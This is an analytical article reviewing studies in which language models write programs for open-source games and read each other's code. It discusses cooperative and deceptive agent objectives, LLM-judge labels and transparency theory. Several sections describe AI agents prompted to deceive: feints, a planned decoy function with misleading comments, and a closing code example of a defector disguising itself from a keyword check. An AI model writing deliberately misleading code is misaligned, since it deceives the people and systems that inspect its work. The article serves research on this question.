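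A program has to do more in the Coin Game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It must navigate the board and predict where the opponent will go. To retaliate, it must also infer from the opponent's movements whether the opponent has been taking the wrong coins. The board may be very small, though. A program that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full calculates distances for a three-by-three grid, where no square is more than two moves from any other.

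The Coin Game was chosen partly because it has no solution as famous as Tit-for-Tat is for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-Tat and similar strategies appear throughout the models' training data, so a model that writes Tit-for-Tat may just be repeating that data.

### The three objectives

All three types of player receive the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your final score", followed by different guidance:

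| Agent type | What the rest of the objective says |
|---|---|
| Payoff-maximizing | Be efficient and strategic, improve your own score, and defend against attempts to reduce it. |
| Cooperative | Pursue the score as cooperatively as you can, without wishing to manipulate, deceive or harm the opponent. Defend your score against exploitation if necessary. |
| Deceptive | Consider misleading the opponent wherever this benefits you. The opponent will see your code in later rounds, so its logic or presentation can mislead. Describe any deception to the developer, who should carry it out without revealing it in the code. |

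The three agents' instructions differ less than their names suggest. The deceptive agent "may consider" deception, so a program that always cooperates honestly still follows its instructions. The payoff-maximizing agent is free to cooperate whenever doing so raises its payoff. All three prompts, including the cooperative agent's, open with the same request for a "winning strategy". That wording is odd for a game in which both players can do well, and it may have made all three agents more competitive.

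The deceptive agent's objective also includes a reminder that the opponent will read its code in later rounds. The other two objectives don't, though those agents could work this out because they receive the opponent's code themselves. Some of the differences between the types may therefore come from the reminder and not from a willingness to deceive.

### Who exploited whom?

Every type of agent generally earned most when its opponent was cooperative. Cooperative agents scored lower against payoff-maximizing and deceptive agents than against each other, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe this exploitation as moderate. Payoff-maximizing agents were the strongest type in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

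Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner show the average payoffs for each pairing only as a chart, so it is hard to say how much "moderate" amounts to. For comparison, these are the scores that some simple programs would get in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma:

| First program | Second program | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| Defects only in round ten | Tit-for-Tat | 32 | 27 |
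| Defects in rounds nine and ten | Tit-for-Tat | 30 | 25 |
| Always defects | Tit-for-Tat | 14 | 9 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 50 | 0 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 10 | 10 |

A cooperative agent that averaged 27 against an opponent's 32 would fit the description of moderate exploitation. The opponent could produce these averages by defecting in the last round of every meta-round, so that the agent loses a little each time. The averages would be the same if both players cooperated throughout nine meta-rounds and the opponent then defected throughout the tenth while the agent kept cooperating, since one round in ten is still a one-sided defection. In that case, the agent would have completely failed to defend itself in one meta-round. Cooperation rates for each meta-round would distinguish the two cases, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report them for these matches.

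They suggest that cooperative objectives may remain viable, at least in some settings, even against agents designed to exploit them. The payoffs fit this reading, but they would also fit if the cooperative agents were easy to exploit and Kimi K2 rarely tried very hard to exploit them, since neither of the other objectives requires it to. One could check this by playing the cooperative agents' programs against a fixed set of hand-written exploiters. If they still lost only a few points, the explanation would be their defences rather than their opponents' restraint.

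### How the code changed

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measure three properties of the programs without running them. One is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, which equals 1 plus the number of decision points. A function that always returns "C" scores 1. The invented program above scores 4 because it has two `if` statements and an `and`.

Halstead effort is meant to estimate how hard a program is to understand. It depends on operators, such as `+` and `==`, and on operands, such as variables and numbers. If a program has n₁ distinct operators and n₂ distinct operands, and uses them N₁ and N₂ times in total, its effort is

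(n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂).

Doubling a program's length without adding new symbols doubles both N₁ and N₂, which quadruples its Halstead effort. Cyclomatic complexity rises only if the added lines contain decisions.

The third measure, the Opponent Script Access Score, tracks whether a program reads its opponent's code at run time. The analysis marks the input that contains the opponent's code and follows it through the program's assignments, function calls and conditions. The score rises the more the program uses that input, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't give the formula. In the invented example, the first test would count towards the score, but the Tit-for-Tat lines would not.

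This score can show that a program uses its opponent's code, but not that it understands the code. A program that only checked whether the code was longer than 500 characters would get some credit. One of the printed plans contains a real example, in which a deceptive agent in the Coin Game observes that its opponent's program inspects its code only for what the agent calls a "meaningless flag".

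Averaged over the six pairings, the three measures changed as follows:

| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity and Halstead effort | Fell throughout | Rose, then dipped in the final meta-round |
| Opponent Script Access Score | Highest in the first meta-round, then much lower | Highest in the first meta-round, then much lower |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explain the simpler code in the Prisoner's Dilemma by saying that agents soon found variants of Tit-for-Tat to be nearly optimal and hard to exploit, and dropped their code-reading logic. This is plausible, since even the best reply to Tit-for-Tat earns only 2 points more than steady cooperation. But the complexity measures can't confirm it, because complexity would also fall if agents gave up on cooperation and wrote programs that always defect, which are even simpler than Tit-for-Tat. A count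 of the Tit-for-Tat variants in each meta-round would help, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't give one.

The Coin Game programs grew more complex but read their opponents' code less at run time, so the added complexity must have come from something else, such as planning routes and predicting the opponent's moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the dip in the final meta-round an end effect. But their printed Coin Game prompt, unlike the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, gives the number of the current meta-round without the total. Unless the total appeared elsewhere in the prompt, the players could not have been reacting to the end of the match, and the dip may be noise.

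Run-time reading was most common in the one meta-round in which the model had no earlier program to study, so the players may later have studied earlier programs instead of reading code at run time. The decline in run-time reading does not show whether visible code made the players more cooperative.

### Labels from a language-model judge

Complexity measures say little about what a program is trying to do. To find out, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every program from the second meta-round onwards. The judge saw the player's private strategy description and code, along with the description and code its opponent had produced in the previous meta-round. It then decided whether each of five labels applied:

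| Label | Meaning | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | No visible reaction to the opponent's previous program | 9.9% of responses overall |
| Exploitation attempt | Tries to take advantage of an apparent weakness in that program | Most frequent among deceptive agents |
| Countermeasure | Defends against something in that program | Strongly favoured by cooperative agents |
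| Direct imitation | Copies that program's core logic | Occasional, mainly among cooperative agents |
| Feint | Seems designed mainly to mislead the opponent | Almost exclusively among deceptive agents |

Payoff-maximizing agents used a mix of countermeasures and exploitation attempts. The pattern was similar in both games, so it is less likely to be specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The abstract describes the "emergence" of cooperative and deceptive strategies, but the agents were prompted to do much of what the judge found. The cooperative objective included defending against exploitation, and the cooperative agents wrote countermeasures. Only the deceptive objective mentioned misleading the opponent, and the deceptive agents were the ones that feinted. In their conference slides, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the finding more accurately as "Strategic mechanisms steerable by objectives".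 The result is still useful because it shows that Kimi K2 could turn a sentence or two about its goals into recognisably different programs, in a game without a well-known strategy to copy.

### What can the judge's labels establish?

Because the judge read the players' private plans, its labels reflect the players' intentions at least as much as their programs. This matters most for feints. Players given the deceptive objective were asked to describe any deception they planned, so the judge could often find it stated outright. The opponent saw only the code, and the judge could label a program a feint even if nothing in that code would fool anyone.

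The plan for the printed Coin Game program called for a decoy function and misleading comments to hide that the program looks one move ahead, but the finished code contains neither. The code-writing prompt may be partly responsible, since it instructs the model to write only the function and leave out comments. A judge that read the plan could reasonably label this program a feint, even though most of the planned disguise is missing from the code the opponent reads.

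The 9.9% figure for independent development has a related problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner take it as evidence that agents kept adapting to their opponents even as run-time reading declined. But the prompt tells every player to begin by analysing the opponent's last program, and the printed example of a strategy description opens with such an analysis. A judge that reads two paragraphs about the opponent's weaknesses will probably see the program that follows as a reaction to them, so even an ordinary Tit-for-Tat that the player would have written anyway could count as a countermeasure.

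Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner could make this evidence much stronger with two more tests. They could have the judge label the code without the plans, which would show how much of each pattern an opponent can see. They could also replace the opponent's program with one from a different run. If the judge still saw a reaction in most cases, the 9.9% figure would be weak evidence about real adaptation.

It is also unclear how to interpret the percentages. According to the main text, the judge scored five separate yes-or-no features, so a program could count as both a countermeasure and an exploitation attempt. But in the printed prompt, the judge's task is to classify the player's approach, and countermeasure and feint are defined by what the program is "primarily designed" to do. This wording makes the judge more likely to pick one main label. If the judge did so, a high rate of exploitation attempts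 would automatically lower the rate of countermeasures and exaggerate the contrast between the agent types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also do not report comparing the labels with human judgements. They did not include GPT-4o among the twelve models they tested on SPARC, so the study does not measure even its basic ability to read strategy code. The differences between agent types are probably real, because they are consistent across two games and match the instructions in the prompts, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

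### One model on both sides

Kimi K2 wrote every program in these matches, so the players had the same training and probably many of the same tendencies. Two copies may both write Tit-for-Tat, organise their code in similar ways and interpret each other's programs unusually easily. Players built on different models might coordinate less well, and might exploit each other more if one model were much better at finding weaknesses in code.

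The findings also depend on the prompts. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which developed a similar idea independently, notes that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study relies mainly on prompting to draw out the reasoning abilities models already have. A different model, or a prompt that didn't ask for a "winning strategy", could therefore produce different programs.

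In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used another model, DeepSeek-V3. They asked two copies of it to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, which is a looser rule than CliqueBot's, which requires identical code. The copies wrote their programs without coordinating, and the programs could compare their code using simple text tools such as keyword searches. In each of ten runs, the two programs played one match of 20 rounds.

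The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and cooperation tended to last once both players had begun. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 out of 306 cases. These totals would fit eight matches with unbroken cooperation, a ninth in which one program defected after a single round of mutual cooperation, and a tenth in which the two programs never cooperated in the same round, though other combinations are possible.

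Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran this experiment to see whether models could write programs that cooperate despite differences in their code. The programs did cooperate, but analyzing each other's code may not have helped. The prompt encouraged the models to start cooperatively and suggested Tit-for-Tat as a fallback if the code analysis was inconclusive. Two Tit-for-Tat programs cooperate in every round without reading each other's code.

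Repeating the main matches with other models would be cheap, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner spent less than $50 on model access for all their experiments, including SPARC. Matches between different models would be especially informative because they would show whether the cooperative agents' programs still perform well against programs written by a model with different habits.

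## Does the visible code cause the cooperation?

Two Tit-for-Tat programs can cooperate for a whole match without reading each other's code, so the visible code may not cause the cooperation in an open-source game. Comparing the results with those from the same game with the code hidden would test this, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no such condition. In all their matches, the programs could read each other's current code. They list this perfect transparency as a limitation, but only because agents outside an experiment might see less of each other's code.

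Their main matches therefore combine three possible causes of cooperation: the objective in the prompt, the repetition of the game and the visible code. Only the objective differs between the agent types, so comparing them gives some evidence about its effect. Repetition and visible code are the same in every match, so the results can't separate their effects.

### How much could repetition explain?

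Repetition could explain much of the cooperation, because the players meet for 100 rounds and see the full record of play. If both reason backwards from the known last round, they should defect from the start. But a model that writes Tit-for-Tat because it has often read about it won't reason that way, and two such models will cooperate to the end whether or not they can see each other's code.

Repeating the game also leaves visible code little room to increase cooperation. Suppose both players would write plain Tit-for-Tat with visible code, and Tit-for-Tat with a defection in the last round with hidden code. Hiding the code would then lower each player's score from 30 to 28 and the cooperation rate from 100% to 90%. An experiment with ten runs per pairing could easily miss a difference of that size. The effect would be much larger if hidden code made the players defect from the first round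 and earn 10 each, but the models would have to carry the backward reasoning through all ten rounds to do that. A single-round game avoids this problem because defecting in it requires no backward reasoning.

Visible code could affect cooperation in the repeated game even if no program ever read it. A player may decide not to write a planned defection into its program if it expects the opponent's language model to study the code before the next meta-round. A record of moves would not reveal that plan until the program carried it out. Programs soon read less of each other's code at run time, which raises the question of why, but this doesn't prove that visibility was irrelevant.

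### Why did run-time reading fall?

In both games, programs read their opponents' code during matches most often in the first meta-round, and much less often after that. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that agents learn to respond to the opponent's observed behaviour instead of reading its code in each match. This is reasonable, since moves are direct evidence of how an opponent behaves, and Tit-for-Tat needs only the last one. But programs already received the current match's moves in the first meta-round, when they read the most code. If history explains the drop, it must be the history of earlier matches, which only becomes available in the second meta-round.

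The opponent's previous program becomes available at the same point. A language model that has studied this program can write its next one in response. For instance, if the opponent wrote Tit-for-Tat, the model can write a program that always cooperates, with no check at run time. This works as long as the opponent doesn't change its program much. Since the old results and the old code arrive together, the timing of the drop fits both explanations equally well. An experimenter could test the two explanations separately by showing some players only the results and others only the code.

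The prompt may also have discouraged programs that read the opponent's code at run time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the strategy prompt and the code-writing prompt mention that a program can analyse the opponent's code with `ast`, Python's code parser. But the code-writing prompt then lists the allowed modules as `random`, `math` and `re`, and forbids import statements. Taken literally, this list rules out the parser and leaves only keyword searches and other text matching. The software also inserts a description of the available utilities into the prompt, which may resolve the conflict, but the paper doesn't include that description.

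This conflict can't be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, run-time reading also fell in the Coin Game, where the printed prompt mentions the parser, has no conflicting list of modules, and invites the player to consider analysing the opponent's current code during the game. Second, the wording in the Prisoner's Dilemma stayed the same from one meta-round to the next, so it could keep run-time reading low throughout but would not by itself produce a drop after the first meta-round. The wording could still cause the drop indirectly if programs that called the parser crashed and the models learned from the results to avoid it, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how often programs crashed.

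The prompt's instruction to begin by analysing the opponent's last program fits the timing better, because it applies only from the second meta-round on. In the first meta-round, the player designs its strategy from a list of inputs that includes the opponent's current code. The prompt therefore moves the model's attention from reading the opponent's code at run time to reading it between rounds.

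The drop probably happens mainly because the models read each other's code between rounds, as the prompt encourages them to do. The evidence favoring this explanation over simple learning from results is weak. Under either explanation, the later programs rely less and less on the mechanism that makes cooperation stable in theory.

Anyone with the submitted programs could measure how much run-time reading mattered, without calling a language model again, by replaying each match with the same random numbers but giving each program an empty text in place of its opponent's code. If both programs made the same moves as in the original match, reading the opponent's code had no effect at run time in that match. This test would not measure deterrence or between-round reading, because both influence the program before the match begins.

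### Cooperation without visible code

Language models can cooperate in repeated games without seeing any code. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two games in which the players choose quantities instead of submitting programs. Each copy ran in its own session and could not see the others' prompts or reasoning.

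In one of the games, players bid for shares of a fixed resource. A player who bids x against an opponent's bid of y receives the fraction x/(x + y) of the resource and pays x. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each player, the payoff is

2x/(x + y) − x.

The Nash equilibrium is for both players to bid 0.5, which earns them 0.5 each. If both bid only 0.1, they still split the resource equally but earn 0.9 each. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could then earn more by deviating. The best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which earns 1.21 and leaves the other player with 0.35.

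What the agents did depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximize this round's payoff and ignore later rounds | Bids converged to the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximize the total over all rounds | Agents changed their actions slowly and cautiously, and the outcome depended on their first moves |
| Maximize the total over ten rounds, with advice on how to cooperate | Two agents lowered their bids and approached the highest joint payoff |

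The detailed advice in the third prompt starts with the fact that everyone gains if all players reduce their bids by the same factor. It then recommends bidding low as a signal, answering a low bid with a low bid, and bidding high to punish exploitation. In one match, the two agents cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bidder calculated that it was earning 0.566, up from 0.50 at the start, and decided to keep its bid at 0.1 because the other might follow.

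Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate when the prompt covers many rounds and makes clear that the game is not zero-sum. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because models given the plain multi-round prompt were mostly cautious, and the prompt that produced cooperation had already described a strategy much like Tit-for-Tat. The study does show that models can follow such a strategy and cooperate without reading each other's code, so repetition and prompting are a credible explanation for cooperation elsewhere.

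Information about other agents' moves still mattered in these games. Groups of more than two agents cooperated about as much as pairs did when each agent could see what every other agent did. When agents saw only the total, they did not approach the best joint outcomes. They couldn't tell who had raised a bid, so they couldn't punish the right player.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, also had models play for a known number of rounds, against each other, human-like strategies and real people. The models did particularly well in the family of games that includes the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in games that require coordination. A high score does not necessarily mean that a model cooperated, since defecting in every round earns the most against an opponent that always cooperates.

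A closer comparison would have models write programs that can't see each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention MLGym, a benchmark in which models write code for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the opponent moves at random. A player can't influence such an opponent, so defection is always best and the benchmark can't show whether two models would sustain cooperation. None of these experiments can replace the missing comparison, because their models, games and prompts all differ from those in the open-source matches.

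### What happened when earlier players could read each other?

Visible code has not reliably led to cooperation in the past. In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Glass describes it as the only open tournament of its kind for arbitrary programs, and reports that the top three entries ignored the opponent's code and played at random. Glass says they came out ahead because the entries that tried to analyse their opponents failed badly.

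Random play may also succeed because a random program can cooperate when its opponent simulates it and then defect in the actual game. Randomness can therefore defeat even an opponent that reads code competently.

A successor tournament in 2014 let programs see their opponents' code and also gave them a built-in, protected way to simulate those opponents. This made the code easier to use by removing one practical obstacle, the risk that two programs simulating each other would never finish. The difference between seeing code and being able to use it matters for language models too, because a model may have its opponent's code but lack the tools or skill to do anything useful with it.

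The 2013 result is limited evidence about cooperation because the ranking records who scored the most points, and a program that exploits cooperators can finish first when most of the others cooperate. The result does show that access to code gave no decisive advantage to the people who wrote programs to use it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 experiment by Hutter as showing that transparent reinforcement-learning agents, which adjust their behaviour in response to rewards, do not converge to cooperative equilibria. But Hutter's own summary is that agents reliably reached mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they could predict each other's decisions and anticipate how the other would learn. They had much more trouble in Chicken, where each player wants a different equilibrium. So the study is better evidence that the effect of transparency depends on the game than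 that transparency fails.

### Changing only the transparency

Duclaux and colleagues have run the kind of controlled comparison that is missing for language models, but their players are small formal programs. They keep the payoffs and the set of available programs fixed and vary only how much each program learns about its opponent. They are interested in settings where people want agents to check each other and cooperation between the agents would be collusion.

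The library has eight programs. Four are the familiar unconditional cooperator, constant defector, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four simulate the opponent against fixed test programs and use the results to choose a move. The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

Each program in this model receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each of the eight programs the opponent might be. The experimenter chooses the rule that turns the opponent's actual program into a belief. Full transparency means the belief puts 100% on the right program, and no transparency means the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

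Between these extremes, the belief puts more weight on programs that resemble the actual one. A program at distance d from the actual one gets weight e^(−d/T), and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. T is a setting that spreads the weight more evenly as it rises. Duclaux and colleagues measure distance in two ways. The behavioural distance counts the opponents in the library against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic distance counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

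A program with an uncertain belief works out how it would act against each of the eight candidates, then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called its caution.

Suppose the opponent submits DUPOC, distance is behavioural and T = 1. The belief then assigns a probability of 67% to DUPOC and spreads the remaining 33% over the other seven programs. DUPOC would cooperate with three programs in the library: itself, the unconditional cooperator, and a one-shot version of Tit-for-Tat. These three have a combined probability of 77%. A DUPOC therefore cooperates with its copy if its caution is 0.7, but defects against it if its caution is 0.8.

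Uncertainty also removes DUPOC's protection against exploitation. The new version can cooperate with a defector if it assigns a high probability to the opponent being a cooperative program.

To compare the two kinds of distance, Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level t, the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average. At each level from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they list all the equilibria and simulate replicator dynamics from many random starting populations.

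Full cooperation appears suddenly as transparency (t) rises. With behavioural distance and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 there is a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural distance | Syntactic distance |
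|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaged over these six caution levels, the simulated populations with behavioural distance end in mutual cooperation 17% of the time at t = 0.2, 67% at t = 0.5 and 100% at t = 1. Only the information differs between these cases, so here transparency causes the cooperation. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, but once full cooperation becomes possible, no simulated population ends in defection.

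The last row of the table follows from how the beliefs are built. The weight e^(−d/T) is never zero, so without full transparency, all eight programs keep some probability, including the constant defector. A program with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it would cooperate with all eight, and only the unconditional cooperator would. The others defect whatever the opponent submits, so the game becomes an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

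More transparency can reduce cooperation. With behavioural distance, partly cooperative equilibria exist in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycle without settling. For a caution of 0.9, the range is t = 0.34 to 0.37, and players there cooperate with each other about 20% of the time. Cooperation disappears at slightly higher transparency and returns only at t = 0.66. The other two ranges are t = 0.03 for a caution of 0.7 and t = 0.13 to 0.15 for a caution of 0.8.

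The single threshold also depends on Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that certain proofs are too long for DUPOC to find. How long these proofs must be is an unsolved question, and the answer affects DUPOC's results against two of the simulating programs. Under the opposite assumption, the exact thresholds change, but full cooperation still appears at high transparency and populations still reach it. At the higher caution levels, however, there is no longer a single threshold, because cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear between those levels and the high ones.

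This result may not fully carry over to language models. The formal programs automatically receive an accurate belief and apply a fixed rule to it, so they can't misread code, write misleading code or change how cautious they are. The experiment shows that visible code can produce cooperation among programs designed to use it, but not whether language models write such programs.

### When a player can deviate without detection

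Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem about when transparency makes no difference. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit and any belief it might receive, there is a replacement that looks the same to the opponent and makes whichever move the player likes. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria (without randomisation) are exactly those of the ordinary game.

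Suppose, for contradiction, that two programs cooperate in equilibrium. The first player can replace their program with one that looks the same but defects. The second program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates. With the usual payoffs, the first player now earns 5 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore mutual defection.

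The theorem's condition holds only when the opponent lacks a fairly large amount of information about the program. For any belief, each group of programs that look alike must contain at least one that cooperates and one that defects. With eight programs, the opponent can therefore receive at most four different signals. Full transparency gives eight signals, so it rules out undetectable deviations.

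The condition is sufficient for transparency to make no difference, but it isn't necessary. In the simulations, any level of transparency above zero gives each of the eight programs a slightly different belief, but at low levels mutual defection is usually the only equilibrium. The information that would reveal a deviation is available, but it doesn't move any program across its threshold, so code can be visible and still have no effect.

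The theorem is relevant to the fall in run-time reading because a program that never uses its opponent's code acts as if the code were hidden. If neither program reads the other's code at run time, either player can add a defection in the last round, and the other program can't respond in that match. The opponent's language model will see the change afterwards, but it can retaliate only if there is another meta-round.

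When programs don't read each other's code, theory predicts no stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma matches, because their length is known. If models keep cooperating anyway, it is because they pass up an available gain, whether from habit, because of their instructions or because the gain is only 2 points. Their cooperation is then neither a program equilibrium nor an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game.

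### A test that could settle it

A one-shot game would remove repetition as an explanation. It could work like this:

1. Two language models, in separate sessions, each write one program for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. There is no later meta-round, and both prompts make this clear.
2. In half of the matches, chosen at random, each program receives the other's code. In the other half it receives an empty text, and the prompt explains that programs can't see each other.
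3. The rest of the prompt is the same in both conditions. It does not recommend cooperation, describe Tit-for-Tat or ask for a "winning strategy", and it names the tools for analysing code without contradiction.
4. After the match, the experimenter runs each program from the shown condition again, once with the code of a constant defector as its input and once with the code of a known conditional cooperator.

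When the code is hidden, defecting is the better choice whatever the other program does. Models may still cooperate because of their training or the wording of the prompt, so measuring the effect of visible code requires comparing how much they cooperate with and without it. If they cooperate about as much in both cases, the visible code is not the cause.

If the models cooperate more when code is visible, the extra runs in step 4 help explain why. A program that cooperates with the conditional cooperator but defects against the constant defector is using its opponent's code as the theory requires. A program that cooperates with both isn't using the code this way, and an opponent could exploit it at no risk. The model that wrote it may have become more cooperative because someone would read the program.

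The experiment would need roughly 90 matches in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mutual cooperation from 50% to 70% at the 5% significance level. The existing study ran each pairing ten times, but with only ten matches in each condition, the experiment would be likely to detect only a difference of about 60 percentage points. The 180 matches would require 360 programs, compared with the 1,200 that Kimi K2 wrote for the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. Running the same two conditions with ten rounds per match would then show how much of the cooperation can be sustained by repeated play alone.

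## Can their programs tell a cooperator from a disguised defector?

A program that reads its opponent's code to decide whether to cooperate can mistakenly reject an opponent that would have cooperated or accept one that defects. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3's programs made this decision and mostly cooperated with each other. But every program came from a prompt that encouraged cooperation with similar programs, and the experiment included no exploiter. The results therefore give some idea of how often the programs rejected each other, but don't show how easily a defector could have fooled them.

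### What the similarity experiment measured

The 20 programs cooperated on 342 of the 400 moves they made in their ten 20-round matches, a rate of 85.5%.

The figure of 305 out of 306 covers only moves made right after a round of mutual cooperation. It must count each player's move separately, since the ten matches contain only 190 rounds that follow another round. The other 94 moves were first moves or came right after a round in which someone defected. The programs cooperated on only 37 of those 94 moves (39%).

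The 305 out of 306 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 306 cases are closer to ten independent observations, one per match. A program's code doesn't change during a match, so a fixed rule that depends only on the code returns the same move in all 20 rounds. Two such programs that accept each other in round one will cooperate to the end. If eight of the ten pairs accepted each other, which would fit the totals, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

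The prompt also suggested ways to judge the opponent. A program could look for signs that the opponent's code resembled its own, or count how often "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appeared in text strings or as return values. It could also treat a program of fewer than five lines as simple and perhaps cooperate with it, and be cautious with a long and complex one.

Length and keyword counts are poor guides. A program that always defects needs only two lines, so the length rule would favour it. The programs also had to return "C" or "D", so an ordinary program might contain neither keyword. A program that relied on the count would then have to use its fallback strategy.

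Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't print any of the 20 programs, so it is unclear how many used these rules. Anyone with the programs could test them without calling a language model. Matches against a few disguised defectors would show how easily a defector can fool them. Pairing all 20 with each other would give 190 matches instead of ten and a much better estimate of how often separately written programs accept each other.

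### What a similarity signal has to reveal

The experiment drew on a theory of cooperation between similar agents. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a game in which each player submits a rule for choosing a move. The rule receives only a number that measures how different the two players' rules are, and doesn't see the opponent's code.

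In their main example, each rule has a threshold and cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than it. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the measured difference never exceeds it, so both always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers their threshold to 0.9, which creates a gap of 0.1:

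- Player 1's rule now cooperates only if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 20% of the time.
- Player 2's rule cooperates only if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, so it defects 10% of the time.

With these payoffs, a player always gains 1 point by defecting and loses 3 when the opponent defects. Player 1 therefore gains 0.2 points from its own defections, loses 0.3 from the opponent's, and earns 2.9 instead of 3. Player 1 would earn even less with a lower threshold and no more with a higher one, so it is an equilibrium for both players to use a threshold of 1.

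The signal has to respond strongly enough to defection. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points instead of 1, so the same change would raise player 1's payoff to 3.08. Cooperation then survives small deviations only if each extra percentage point of defection makes the opponent defect at least two-thirds of a percentage point more often. In the example, the opponent defects only half a percentage point more often. Tit-for-Tat has the same threshold, since it sustains cooperation only if the probability of another round is at least 2/3.

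The signal must also depend on the rule that chooses the move. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a constant signal leaves only the equilibria of the ordinary game. They make the same point about tags, which are labels that players choose separately from their rules. A defector can choose the cooperators' tag, so the only equilibrium in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is for both to defect. Tags sometimes sustain some cooperation in simulations of evolving populations, but only because new cooperative tags keep appearing as defectors take over the old ones. Words in source code can work like tags, since a programmer can rename a variable without changing the program's moves.

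Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with a suitable one-bit signal, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee for themselves. But the signal in their proof reports a match only when both players submit exactly the prescribed rules, so it is as fragile as an exact text match.

They also trained small neural networks to play a more complex version of the game. Networks that learned only by responding to each other generally ended in mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation. But they warn that a network that can tell copies of itself from random opponents may still fail to recognise a trained opponent that is uncooperative. The DeepSeek-V3 experiment has a similar limitation, because its programs never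 faced an opponent designed to exploit them.

Language models sometimes cooperate on the basis of a similarity score alone. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and a score for their similarity to the other player, but no code. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. The score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting could not lower it, and under the usual game-theoretic assumptions it gave the model no reason to cooperate. A model maximising its own payoff can justify cooperating only if it treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar player will choose, and philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound.

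Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models what the score was supposedly based on, in some cases random coin tosses or die rolls. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when told the scores were random. Two others mostly ignored the random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. The fifth defected whatever the score. These results suggest that a forged score could be an effective disguise, though they don't show how the models would read code.

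### How to fool a keyword count

This invented recogniser uses the prompt's keyword suggestion in a crude form. It cooperates if "cooperate" appears in the opponent's code more often than "defect":

```python
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    text = opponent_program_code.lower()
    if text.count("cooperate") > text.count("defect"):
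        return "C"
    return "D"
```

A defector can pass this check by giving a variable a misleading name:

```python
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    cooperate = "D"
    return cooperate
```

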